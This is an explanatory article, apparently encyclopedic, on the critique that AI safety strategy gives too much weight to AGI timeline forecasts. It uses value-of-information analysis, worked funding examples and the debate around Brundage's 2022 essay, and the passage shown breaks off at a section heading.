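# The critique that AI safety strategy gives too much weight to timeline estimates

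## What the critique says and where it came from

In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. People in the field put a good deal of effort into producing, comparing and revising them. Some of their colleagues think much of that effort is wasted because the date seldom changes what anyone should do. They argue that other factors affect that more: how fast AI improves once it nears human level, how hard it is to make safe, who builds it first, and what condition governments and other institutions are in when that happens.

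Two hypothetical trustees of a small foundation both believe that advanced AI could take control away from humanity, and both want to spend the foundation's money on preventing it. One expects AI to do all the work of AI research by the end of 2035, the other by the end of 2045. They are considering a proposal to teach university students about AI safety. Do they need to resolve their ten-year disagreement before they vote?

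The research group Forethought compares what would be worth doing if full automation of AI research came in 2027, 2035 or 2045 in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note it describes as rough. It rates outreach to students as much less valuable in the 2027 case than in the other two. On that judgement, the trustees can vote the same way on student outreach while still disagreeing about 2035 and 2045. If the first trustee had said 2027, the vote might well split. A second proposal, to build up AI safety research in China, could divide them even at 2035 and 2045, because that work takes a long time and because China is more likely to lead in AI the later the milestone comes. Whether the trustees' disagreement matters therefore depends on which dates they disagree about and what they are deciding. The critics expect most real decisions to resemble the vote on student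 outreach, where people with different timelines can support the same choice.

### The terms

An arrival date is the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. The milestone has to be stated each time because people use terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) to mean quite different things. Strictly, a person's timelines are a probability distribution over arrival dates, and a single year leaves out most of that information. For example, *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes a distribution published by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

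Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, gives as examples AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because most plans need to have their effect before AI reaches it. Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, would rather date the period in which people make the most important decisions about AI, some of which they may have already made.

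Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, whenever that begins. A takeoff could start in 2028 and last ten years, or start in 2045 and last two months. Alignment difficulty is how much and what kind of work it takes to make very capable AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

The remaining terms come from the study of decisions. A fact is decision-relevant if learning it would change which action is best. A robust action is among the best at every plausible value of an uncertain variable. The student programme is robust for trustees who are sure the date lies between 2035 and 2045. Lead time is the time between starting a project and its first useful results. The value of perfect information is the gain in expected payoff from learning a variable's true value before choosing. If one action is best at every plausible date,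 the value of perfect information about the date is zero.

### Two claims that come apart

Critics tend to make two claims together, though either can be true without the other. The decision claim is that the arrival date of advanced AI rarely changes which action is best. The attention claim is that arrival dates get more discussion than they deserve.

First, the decision claim could be true and the attention claim false. In that case, no researcher would switch projects on learning when advanced AI will arrive. But people who argue about timelines have to look closely at what current systems can do and what kind of system might come next, and those findings do lead researchers to change projects. The discussion could then be worth the time even though the estimate it produces changes no one's project. It could also be worth the time simply because it took so little.

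Levin illustrates the reverse case with a deliberately oversimplified example. Someone is choosing between an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree that would make each later year of work 40% more useful. The example assumes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and that only work done before then counts. The job gives seven years of work, and the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the value, which is also seven. A one-year change in the arrival date would therefore settle the choice. The degree would come out ahead by 8.4 to 8 if transformative AI arrived at the end of 2034, and the job by 6 to 5.6 if it arrived at the end of 2032.

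And yet this person may have little to gain from reading more forecasts, because no forecaster can tell 2032 from 2034. Ord's own 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 years away to 100. An afternoon spent finding out whether the degree really adds 40% looks like a better investment: at 30% it loses to the job, at 50% it beats it, and former students can be asked. Here the date matters and still gets too much attention. (Levin treats the single date only as a first step and goes on to replace it with a distribution.)

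The claim that timeline estimates rarely change decisions depends on whose decisions one counts. A student might ignore a danger fifty years off but change career over one ten years off, in which case their biggest decision depends on the date. The claim is most plausible for people who have already chosen their career.

Both complaints are also distinct from the view that nobody can know the date. Ord holds that view firmly, and concludes from it that governments should insure against early arrival, while people already working on AI risk should keep some money and talent in projects that need five years or more to produce results. Uncertainty about a fact does not show that the fact is irrelevant. If anything, perfect information is valuable only when one is uncertain.

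The critics are not saying that AI is far off, either. Someone who argues that safety work can wait because AI is fifty years away is basing the whole decision on the date, which is the opposite of the decision claim. *The only important ASI timeline* (2025), a LessWrong post, comes nearer to the critics' position. It argues that the risk is the same whether artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 5 years or in 20, so long as it arrives within the reader's lifetime. But that argument is about the size of the danger, and a danger of the same size may still call for different work if there are 5 years to prepare rather than 20.

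### How "when" became the first question

For a long time, people's timeline estimates determined whether they thought the field of AI safety should exist. Ord relays an observation by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner about the years before ChatGPT. People with "short" timelines then expected AGI in ten to twenty years, and concluded that work should start immediately because preparation could take a long time. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next thirty years, and concluded that any work on controlling it was premature.

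Ivan Vendrov offered a similar explanation in 2022, guessing that timelines had drawn so much investigation because many people use them to decide whether to work on AI safety at all. Such people far outnumber the alignment researchers who are choosing between approaches. He added that clear, robust models showing that AGI could come soon had proved a good way to convince the unconvinced. This was a guess in a comment thread, not based on a survey, but it fits Toner's account. It would also explain how timelines could remain a leading topic among people who had long since reached their own answer.

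Vendrov was commenting on one of two critical posts published that year. In the first, a policy researcher at OpenAI argued that most of the actions the field needed were the same on any reasonable timeline. In August, *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) made a similar case about the choice of research projects. Vendrov preferred what he called a weaker claim, which keeps the attention claim and omits the decision claim: dates are not uniquely relevant to strategy, and the next hour of forecasting work would do more good on other questions.

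Another commenter under Wentworth's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, expected some readers to defend the narrow claim that timelines matter little to alignment research, then act as if they had established the broad claim that timelines matter little to any kind of strategy. He thought that people who work on policy find timelines quite relevant to their decisions. His warning still applies, because much of the disagreement about the critique depends on whether "the best action" means a researcher's next project, a funder's budget or a law.

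The critique came back in 2025. Timeline forecasts shortened early that year, when AI companies released models trained to reason at length before answering. In the second half of the year, according to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, forecasts became longer than they had been before those models appeared. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025), writing as the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, complained that most such updates have no bearing on a strong intervention.

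Experts' timelines then shortened again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recounts researching a video on why those timelines were getting longer, only for a new generation of coding agents to reverse the trend by the time he published it. When he reviewed the evidence again in July 2026, item by item, his own estimate moved about one year earlier. That could support the attention claim, since a great deal of argument had produced a modest shift. But Wiblin, who had long been ambivalent about slowing AI development and had declined to sign a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause, now favoured giving researchers extra time, and he cited shorter timelines among his reasons.

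### How far forecasts now spread

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, publishes dates for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly closer again. Brendan Halstead, who was new to the forecasts, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. The group also stated explicitly that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

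In November METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with a much larger revision to their forecasts for a further milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. All the authors now expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast among them, a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

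Other forecasters predict different milestones. Ord reports that within five years, users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, shortened their average forecast of the time left until AGI from about 50 years to about 5. He cites Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines.

| Forecast | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
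| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Erdil, as cited by Ord | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

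The forecasts in the table span 18 years, but a good part of that gap is not disagreement. They are for different milestones, and a company could do without its programmers long before AI could do every job that people now do remotely. They also depend on different conditions. Someone who expects governments to slow AI down could accept every number in the AI Futures model and still name a later year. Every forecast except the first also predates METR's November estimate.

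People still disagree widely about dates even when they are predicting the same milestone. Wiblin found people in the AI industry who thought superintelligence might be here in 2028 and others who put it 15, 20 or 25 years away. The November estimate has not produced agreement either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. His advice to planners is close to a demand for robust action. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails without a fallback when the crucial events come later. But he also reports having seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027, so an action that is the best available at every plausible date can still be inadequate at the early ones.

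## How to test whether a strategic variable changes the best action

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has a procedure for checking whether an action is robust. The analyst lists the options and the possible states of the world, gives each state a probability, and estimates what each option would achieve in each state. From these estimates, the analyst calculates each option's expected value. The analyst then calculates the value of perfect information about one variable by supposing that its true value will be known before the choice is made.

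Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out this calculation in "Information Value Theory", a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He called the person who is never wrong a clairvoyant. For a variable X, the formula is:

Value of perfect information about X = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[payoff | a, x] − maxₐ E[payoff | a]

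The first term is the expected payoff from learning X before choosing the best action, a. It averages the best expected payoff at each possible value x, weighted by the probability of that value. The second term is the expected payoff of the best action chosen without knowing X. The difference is never negative, because one can always ignore what one learns about X. It is also the most that any real study of X could be worth.

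In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or what its lowest rival will bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The rival's bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much, because the company could then decide whether to win the contract.

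How unsure people are about something is a poor guide to how much they would gain by finding out. Howard thought attempts to apply Claude Shannon's information theory outside communications had mostly failed because the theory deals with probabilities and ignores consequences. People still use the phrase "value of information" both for how much information changes beliefs and for how much it improves decisions. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models come up with informative forecasting questions, uses it in the first sense, scoring questions by how far their answers would shift beliefs about some later event. A question about next year's AI systems could score very well by moving a researcher's median timeline estimate by five years, yet be worth nothing in Howard's sense because the researcher carries on with the same project.

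### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the payoffs are in arbitrary units of good done. A foundation can fund either researchers to apply today's alignment methods to new AI systems or a campaign for a slowdown in AI development. Transformative AI arrives either early or late, and alignment is either tractable or hard. Each possibility has a probability of one half, and the two variables are independent. "Early" and "late" describe when transformative AI would arrive without the campaign, since a successful slowdown would change the date.

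| Option | Early, tractable | Late, tractable | Early, hard | Late, hard | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply today's methods | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Campaign for a slowdown | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With no further information, the foundation should campaign. Suppose a clairvoyant offers to reveal the date. If the date is early, today's methods have an expected payoff of 2 (the average of 4 and 0), the same as campaigning. If it is late, their expected payoff is 1.5, which is worse than campaigning. The foundation loses nothing by campaigning in either case, so learning the date is worth 0.

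Learning how difficult alignment is would be worth much more. Today's methods score 3.5 to the campaign's 1 if alignment is tractable, and 0 to the campaign's 3 if it is hard. A foundation that knew the difficulty would expect 3.25, the average of 3.5 and 3, instead of the 2 it expects now, so the information is worth 1.25.

The date affects how much good the foundation does, since today's methods achieve more if transformative AI comes early, but it doesn't affect the choice. The zero value of learning the date is a little fragile because it depends on the tie in the early case. If today's methods scored 5 instead of 4 when AI is early and alignment tractable, learning the date would be worth 0.25. Learning the difficulty would still be worth more, at 1.5.

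### Adding a third option

Suppose the foundation also considers training new researchers. Whether alignment is tractable or hard, training has a payoff of 0 if transformative AI arrives early, because the trainees are not ready in time, and 5 if it arrives late. Its expected payoff is 2.5, which makes it the best choice if the foundation knows nothing more.

| | Two options | With training added |
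|---|---|---|
| Best choice without more information | Campaign (2) | Training (2.5) |
| Value of learning the date | 0 | 1.0 |
| Value of learning the difficulty | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Value of learning both | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Learning the date was worth nothing before, but it is now worth more than learning the difficulty. If the foundation learns the date is late, it trains researchers and gets 5. If it learns the date is early, it campaigns and gets 2. The average is 3.5, which is 1.0 more than it expects from training without knowing the date. The value of learning the difficulty has fallen from 1.25 to 0.75. The foundation would still use today's methods if alignment were tractable and campaign if it were hard, for an expected payoff of 3.25. But with no information it can now train researchers and expect 2.5, whereas its best option before gave 2.

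The two columns make the same assumptions about AI and differ only in the available options. The claim that "alignment difficulty matters more than the date" is therefore incomplete until we know the options. The date could be irrelevant to a researcher choosing between two projects that would both finish this year, but relevant to a funder who could start a training programme. *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* (Merkhofer, 1977) studies the same dependence in economic decisions, where the value of information varies with how free the decision-maker is to act on it.

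The choice of projects to compare can easily bias the test unintentionally. Omitting every project that takes years to produce results will make timelines look unimportant, while including a long project that no one could carry out will make them look more important than they are.

### Break-even probabilities

The foundation can choose well without knowing when transformative AI will arrive, as long as it knows whether the probability of early arrival is above or below the break-even point. Training beats campaigning by 3 if transformative AI is late (5 against 2) and loses to it by 2 if transformative AI is early (0 against 2), so the two options are equally good when the probability of early arrival is 3 / (3 + 2), or 0.6. The foundation should train researchers below that probability and campaign above it. Today's methods are never the single best option, because they match campaigning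 only when early arrival is certain.

A forecaster can raise the probability of "early" from 0.15 to 0.45 without giving the foundation a reason to act differently, whereas a move from 0.58 to 0.62 reverses the decision because it crosses the threshold at which the best action changes. Most small updates don't cross that threshold, so they don't affect the decision.

At 0.62, though, campaigning has an expected payoff of 2 and training 1.9, so a foundation that missed the update would lose only 0.1. A foundation still training researchers at 0.9 would lose 1.5. The updates worth noticing are those that move the probability well past the break-even point.

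Doctors routinely make this sort of judgement. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, describes patients whose chest pain is typical of coronary artery disease and who have a 90% chance of having the disease before any test. An abnormal result on an exercise test raises that chance to 98%, and a normal result lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at well below 76%, so the result would not change their decision to treat. The test would be more useful for a patient whose initial chance of disease was close to the level at which the doctor would start treatment.

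Testing also has a downside, so *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derives two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test first between them. The foundation faces the same kind of choice. Suppose it would lose 0.6 units by finding out the date for certain. Finding out is then worthwhile only if the probability of "early" is between 0.3 and 0.8. Below 0.3 the foundation should train researchers without finding out the date, and above 0.8 it should campaign without finding out. Knowing the date is worth most, 1.2 units, at the break-even probability of 0.6.

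Which scenario to prepare for depends on how likely each one is and how much good one's work could do in it. *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* (Cotton-Barratt, 2017), a set of slides from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares work suited to different scenarios by multiplying the ratio of their odds by the ratio of the leverage one has in each. It can therefore be right to prepare for AI arriving early even if that is unlikely. For example, if early arrival is a third as likely as late arrival, work that helps only in the early case is better than work that helps only in the late case if it would do more than three times as much good in its own scenario.

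### A case from epidemiology

Public health researchers have run this test on real models. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, forecasts of case numbers varied enormously, and people argued intensely over them. In *Essential information* (2017), Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues ran 37 published models on a simulated population of 10,000. With no intervention, the models projected from 184 to 9,887 cases.

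The researchers then compared five interventions in every model, assuming each would change whatever it targeted by 30%. The models differed much less on which intervention was best than on how severe the outbreak would be. Reducing transmission at funerals was the best option in 22 of the 37 models and among the top two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community was best in another 10 and among the top two in 33.

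Knowing which model was right would have cut the expected number of cases by 11%. Learning only the right model structure (whether to represent hospitals and funerals separately, for example) would have achieved 82% of that reduction, compared with 12% for learning only whether the caseload would be high or low. The caseload dominated the public argument, but knowing it was much less useful for choosing an intervention than knowing the right model structure, a technical question that few outsiders had heard of.

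Critics say the same about AI timelines. This case shows that a field can end up in that position, but it is not evidence that AI safety has. All five interventions acted directly on the outbreak in progress. None resembled the training programme in the invented example, which made the date matter because its value depends on how long there is before the results are needed.

The Ebola result also depended on assuming that a 30% change was equally achievable for every intervention. Li, Ferrari and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*. They grouped the interventions into three classes and allowed for uncertainty about how much each would achieve per dollar spent. Resolving uncertainty about the disease was most valuable with a large budget, but with a small budget, finding out how well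 the interventions worked was equally valuable.

AI strategists are also uncertain about both the world and how well their options would work, but arguments about timelines and alignment difficulty address only the first. The campaign's payoff of 3 when alignment is hard might stand for a 30% chance of achieving 10 and a 70% chance of achieving nothing. In that case, learning beforehand whether the campaign would succeed is worth 0.9 units, which is more than learning how hard alignment is and nearly as much as learning the date. A debate about which feature of the future matters most can easily overlook whether an option would work.

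### Limits of the test

A variable with a high value of perfect information may still not be worth studying, because perfect information may be unavailable. In the example with three options and a one-half probability of early arrival, a forecaster who is right 70% of the time about whether transformative AI will be early or late is worth 0.25 units to the foundation, a quarter of the value of perfect information. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a forecast of "early" raises the probability of early arrival only to the break-even point. A study of alignment difficulty, if it could be right 90% of the time, would be worth about 0.48 units, nearly twice as much as the 70% forecaster, even though perfect knowledge of the difficulty is worth less than perfect knowledge of the date. The attention claim can therefore hold here even though the decision claim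 fails, as in the choice between a policy job and a master's degree.

Whether a variable changes the best action is a separate question from whether one can influence it. Cotton-Barratt suggests trying to change a variable only if one can affect it significantly, it significantly affects the chance of a good outcome, and one knows which direction is good. He gives the amount of well-directed safety work as a good target and timelines as a bad one, though anyone campaigning for a pause today disagrees with him about timelines. He still considers timelines relevant to choosing what work to do, and gives the example of a 5-year timeline versus a 50-year one.

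Finally, a variable may barely affect which action is best but greatly affect how much of it to do. Li and colleagues wrote of their 2017 result that the expected caseload hardly affected which intervention was best but did indicate how much effort stopping the epidemic would take. The equivalent question in AI safety is how fast a funder should spend its money. *How important are accurate AI timelines*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a funder that is unsure whether the median date for AGI is 2027 or 2039 and has to decide how much to spend each year.

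In the post's main worked example, a funder certain of the earlier dates would raise its chance of success by 35% if it became certain of the later ones and revised its spending to match. (Success means AGI going well, with later successes discounted.) The opposite change of mind would raise it by 20%. The post's summary gives gains of a similar size but attaches the larger one to the opposite change, so it is unclear which change gains more. All these numbers depend on the author's guesses about the returns to spending. A shift of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence gained it little or nothing, much as a small move past the break-even point gained the foundation only 0.1. The author also thought that funders were then spending so far below the best rate, even for the later dates, that they should spend more whichever dates they believed.

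The test can also cover how fast to spend, since "spend a tenth of the endowment this year" and "spend a third" can go on the list of options like any others. People tend to leave them off because they think of strategy as a choice between kinds of work. Two trustees who both put the probability of early arrival below 0.6 could agree to fund the training programme but still need to discuss arrival dates to settle its budget.

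## The argument that the best actions are the same at any plausible date

In July 2022, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (Brundage, 2022) that most of the necessary actions are the same on any reasonable timeline. Several impressive language and image models had come out within a few months, which set people arguing about whether to expect AGI sooner. Brundage estimated that capable people had put at least dozens of years of work into that question, and possibly hundreds or thousands. He had done some of the work himself and meant to do more. He thought the date mattered far more than a random research topic, but he suspected that many of his readers expected too much from studying it further, a judgement he later revised.

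### Brundage's six reasons

Three of the six reasons support the attention claim, and would hold even if the date mattered a lot to decisions. Brundage argued that timeline research had largely achieved one of its two purposes, showing that AGI was worth taking seriously. By 2022 there were credible surveys of machine learning researchers, a book on the subject by a co-author of the leading AI textbook, and government reports that mentioned AGI without dismissing it. He doubted that slightly better evidence of the same kind would persuade anyone who had seen all this and remained unconvinced, and he thought it didn't have to, because governments can make policy without a consensus. The reason he called weakest, and offered only as a possible tie-breaker, was about reputation. Effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good) might seem to prefer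 speculating about dates to dealing with AI systems that already existed.

Timeline research is also meant to inform decisions, and on this point Brundage defends the decision claim. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, because they knew what OpenAI and other organisations were working on. The forecast came true, but it didn't help them prepare all that much. People still had to examine each new system, deal with risks that he thinks nobody could have anticipated, coordinate with other organisations and persuade those who had ignored the forecasts. He saw no reason why AGI would be very different.

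This case is useful because nobody can blame the quality of the forecast. But it covers only two years and concerns people who already worked at OpenAI. Brundage says people have to be there at the time to have an effect. Someone choosing a degree in 2017 who wanted to be there in 2022 might have found the same forecast useful.

Brundage also reported that in about a decade of AI policy work he had seen few cases where more confidence about dates would have helped much, though he admitted that this was a hand-wavy reason. He meant the confidence people can realistically get from expert surveys or trend projections, as opposed to a message from the future. Howard's clairvoyant could provide such a message, so Brundage's experience is compatible with a high value of perfect information about the date.

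His main argument for the decision claim is a list of things on which he thought people needed to make progress as quickly as possible, whatever the date:

- better norms about what AI researchers publish
- more rigorous assessment and management of the risks of AI systems
- more coordination among the organisations building powerful AI, so that they don't each reinvent the same safety measures
- competent, well-intentioned people in companies and governments
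- the beginnings of serious AI regulation
- basic safety and policy research

Much of this work is useful now as well as later. A company that manages the risks of today's systems properly makes them safer and gains experience that will affect how it handles the next ones. Brundage thought that even raising awareness depended less on dates than it might have five years earlier, because campaigners could now alarm policymakers by pointing to what AI could already do.

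Brundage agreed that the best actions would differ between AGI in 1 year and AGI in 100, but he thought they mostly wouldn't over a more reasonable range. His example of a reasonable view in 2022 was that AGI would probably arrive this century but probably not in the next few years. One commenter cared whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1% or above 10%, but much less whether it was one third or two thirds. Another asked about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027. That comparison was unusual in 2022, but the early end of the plausible range has since moved close to the 1-year extreme, so Brundage's argument could have been right then and be wrong now.

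Brundage named three kinds of evidence that would shift his view. The first was several historical cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline research, when the general evidence that AGI was possible this century would not have justified the change. The second was realistic examples of different dates, within a reasonable range, leading to substantially different policies. The third was evidence that timeline research helps a great deal with other valuable work. His critics mostly tried to supply examples of the second kind.

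Some readers objected to the actions on the list. One commenter thought AI companies had little to coordinate on because nobody knew how to align AGI, guessed that most efforts to place well-intentioned people in those companies had done more harm than good, and doubted that regulation would help. This disagreement was mainly about how hard alignment is, so agreeing to ignore the date would not have settled it. Brundage replied that he should have distinguished between actions that were insensitive to timelines under his own model of the world and actions that every reasonable observer would endorse.

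### Projects that could use up all the money

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how superhuman AI might develop, replied to Brundage that some projects are so expensive that the probability of powerful AGI arriving early determines whether they are worth doing. If a project is useful only when AGI of this kind arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of arrival by then doubles the chance that anyone will use the result, so it justifies spending twice as much.

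For example, suppose the result would be worth $4 billion if AGI arrived within ten years and nothing otherwise. A funder should be willing to pay up to $400 million for it if the probability of AGI in that period is 10%, and up to $800 million if it is 20%. If the project cost $600 million, it would be a mistake at 10% but good value at 20%. If it cost $5 million, it would be good value even at 1%. Most of the items on Brundage's list can start cheaply, which helps explain why he found that their value depended so little on dates. But the money spent doesn't include the value of what the people involved could have done instead. As another commenter pointed out, persuading talented people to work on alignment also means persuading them not to work on something else.

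Brundage asked Shulman for examples. He suspected that any project big enough to absorb nearly all of effective altruists' funds would be an attempt to change the date of AGI rather than a bet on a particular date. Shulman answered that US political spending could absorb billions of dollars a year, and AI labs and chip production could each absorb tens of billions or more. He said that keeping one preferred lab at the cutting edge could take all the movement's funds and more. He also mentioned protective equipment, better pathogen detection and medical countermeasures against pandemics, all of which competed with AI projects for money.

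Brundage conceded that funding a preferred lab or its computing power could be more sensitive to timelines than the policy work on his list. He said that if he rewrote the essay, he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample that justified some further timeline research. But he thought such funding was less sensitive to timelines than it first appeared. A preferred lab could be worth funding even if AGI were further off, because it might shape norms, policies and public attitudes in the meantime. If funding it was a bad idea, the reason was probably something like the risk of speeding up a race, rather than the date.

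Brundage's concession also covered the choice between alignment projects. A technical researcher had written that with 5 years left they would scale up the most promising existing methods, with 10 they would look for new concepts to scale up later, and with 20 they would concentrate on clarifying the problems and mentoring other people. The difference between 5 and 10 years mattered a great deal to them, much more than the difference between 20 and 25. They guessed that between a quarter and half of AI safety researchers would find better timelines similarly useful. This is one person's view, but their plans change the kind of work they would do, which is harder to reconcile with Brundage's argument than a change in budget.

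Shulman added that AI timelines also reduce the value of slow projects in other fields. If the median date for AGI is 20 years away, he wrote, a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important, because there is only a 50% chance of reaching year 20 without AGI and a smaller chance of reaching year 30. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year until it arrives, a median of 20 years implies a 35% chance that the technology will be ready before AGI. A median of 40 years raises that to 59%. The calculation assumes that AGI would make the technology redundant, which is plausible for a vaccine that AGI could help develop much faster. A foundation that funds both AI safety and pandemic prevention might therefore need a timeline estimate to divide its money between them, even if it would choose the same AI safety projects at any date.

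### A reply with confidence levels attached

In December 2022, Siméon Campos answered Brundage more systematically in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022). He argued that a difference of more than a couple of years does change what people working on AI governance should do. He compared AGI arriving before and after 2030, and gave his confidence that each strategy would be more promising in one case than in the other.

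| Strategy | More promising if AGI arrives | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a security mindset in the companies developing AI | Before 2030 | 85% |
| Aim outreach at senior researchers and highly motivated young people | Before 2030 | 80% |
| Be wary of large-scale coordination efforts | Before 2030 | 80% |
| Focus on corporate governance | Before 2030 | 75% |
| Avoid publicising AGI risk to the general public | Before 2030 | 60% |
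| Focus on general community building | After 2030 | 90% |
| Build an AI safety community in China | After 2030 | 80% |
| Coordinate with national governments | After 2030 | 65% |

Most of these judgements rest on predictions about who will be building AI. Campos was 85% confident that, if AGI came before 2030, an organisation already trying to build it would succeed first. He counted fewer than 15 such companies, few enough for advocates to approach individually. If AGI came later, he expected more companies (90%) and some governments (80%) to be trying to build it, and more suppliers of computing power (90%). He was also 85% confident that China would be more likely to lead after 2030 than before, though he gave it only a 35% chance of catching up with Western companies by 2035.

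Campos was 90% confident that community building is more promising if AGI comes after 2030, but that figure doesn't measure how much more promising it is. He also thought it promising on shorter timescales. If community building were the best use of a funder's money whether AGI came before or after 2030, Campos could be correct and the funder still wouldn't need to know the date. To refute Brundage, Campos needs two strategies whose ranking reverses depending on when AGI arrives.

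Brundage wanted to get serious regulation started on any timeline. Campos was 70% confident that if AGI came before 2030, national policy would have no strong positive effects, such as forcing companies to isolate their best models while training them. He reasoned that US public opinion would probably need more than seven years to shift far enough. He therefore thought that the earlier AGI came, the more valuable work with companies would be relative to work with governments. An advocate with time for only one might need to know when AGI will come to choose between them.

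Campos described his estimates as easy to overturn, and at least one piece of his advice depended on something other than the date. He recommended keeping quiet in public about AGI risk only while governments knew little about AGI, because publicity might encourage them to join the race. That condition had probably lapsed by the time Shulman gave an interview to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, since a recent US executive order already required reports to the government about the training of powerful new models. Even someone who still expected AGI before 2030 would have had to revise the advice.

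A commenter called alexrjl objected to treating a timeline as a single year, noting that moving the median by two years usually shifts the probability of AGI by any given year only a few percentage points. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving stays constant until it arrives, moving the median from 10 years to 12 lowers the probability of arrival within 5 years from 29% to 25%, and within 10 years from 50% to 44%, and few decisions would change because of differences this small.

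Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution, and he wanted them to support AI safety in China even though his own timelines were fairly short. He thought this demanded too much of individuals and even of organisations, which would do better to pick a year by which they wanted to have solved their part of the problem. That year need not be based on their own median timeline. Delaney argued in *What timelines to act on* that people at leading AI companies and in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all assign the same probabilities. On that view, someone who moves from a university to an AI company may have more reason to change their plans than someone who has just read a new forecast.

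### Plans that every forecast disturbs

Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, applied the argument to choosing a project. If every small update to the forecasts matters to a plan, she wrote, the plan is probably too fragile to be worth working on. She contrasted such plans with her own campaign for an indefinite pause on developing the most capable AI models until it is safe to continue. In her view, a pause has been worth seeking since AI companies passed the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and remains so if AI improves faster than expected.

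Elmore had seen people abandon projects that might not reach their peak until 2029 to spend months looking for something faster, and usually worse. She was thinking of people around PauseAI who considered protests and in-person organising too slow and wanted to concentrate on going viral on social media. She thought they were forgetting the good a project does before its peak. Suppose a campaign would do 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second and so on, up to 5 in its fifth. If AGI arrives at the end of the third year, the campaign has done 6 units. Someone who drops it at the start, searches for half a year and then does 2 units a year has done 5 by then. Her point applies less to a project that does no good until it is finished.

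Her rule works well for small updates, but less well as a reason to prefer plans that succeed at any date. A plan that works only at some dates can still be the best one available if it does enough good when it succeeds, as the foundation's training programme was.

Several people who shared Elmore's impatience still thought that large differences in dates mattered. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, strongly agreed that people talk about timelines too much, but thought it was relevant to decisions whether timelines were roughly 2 years, 5 years, 20 years or much longer. Benjamin Todd, who was writing a career guide for 80,000 Hours, opposed adjusting plans from month to month, but thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many effective altruists to reassess their plans, because building the general movement now looked less attractive than working directly on AI.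 Elmore herself called career planning one of the better reasons to think about timelines. Her complaint was mainly about people choosing between interventions.

### Five decisions that turn on dates

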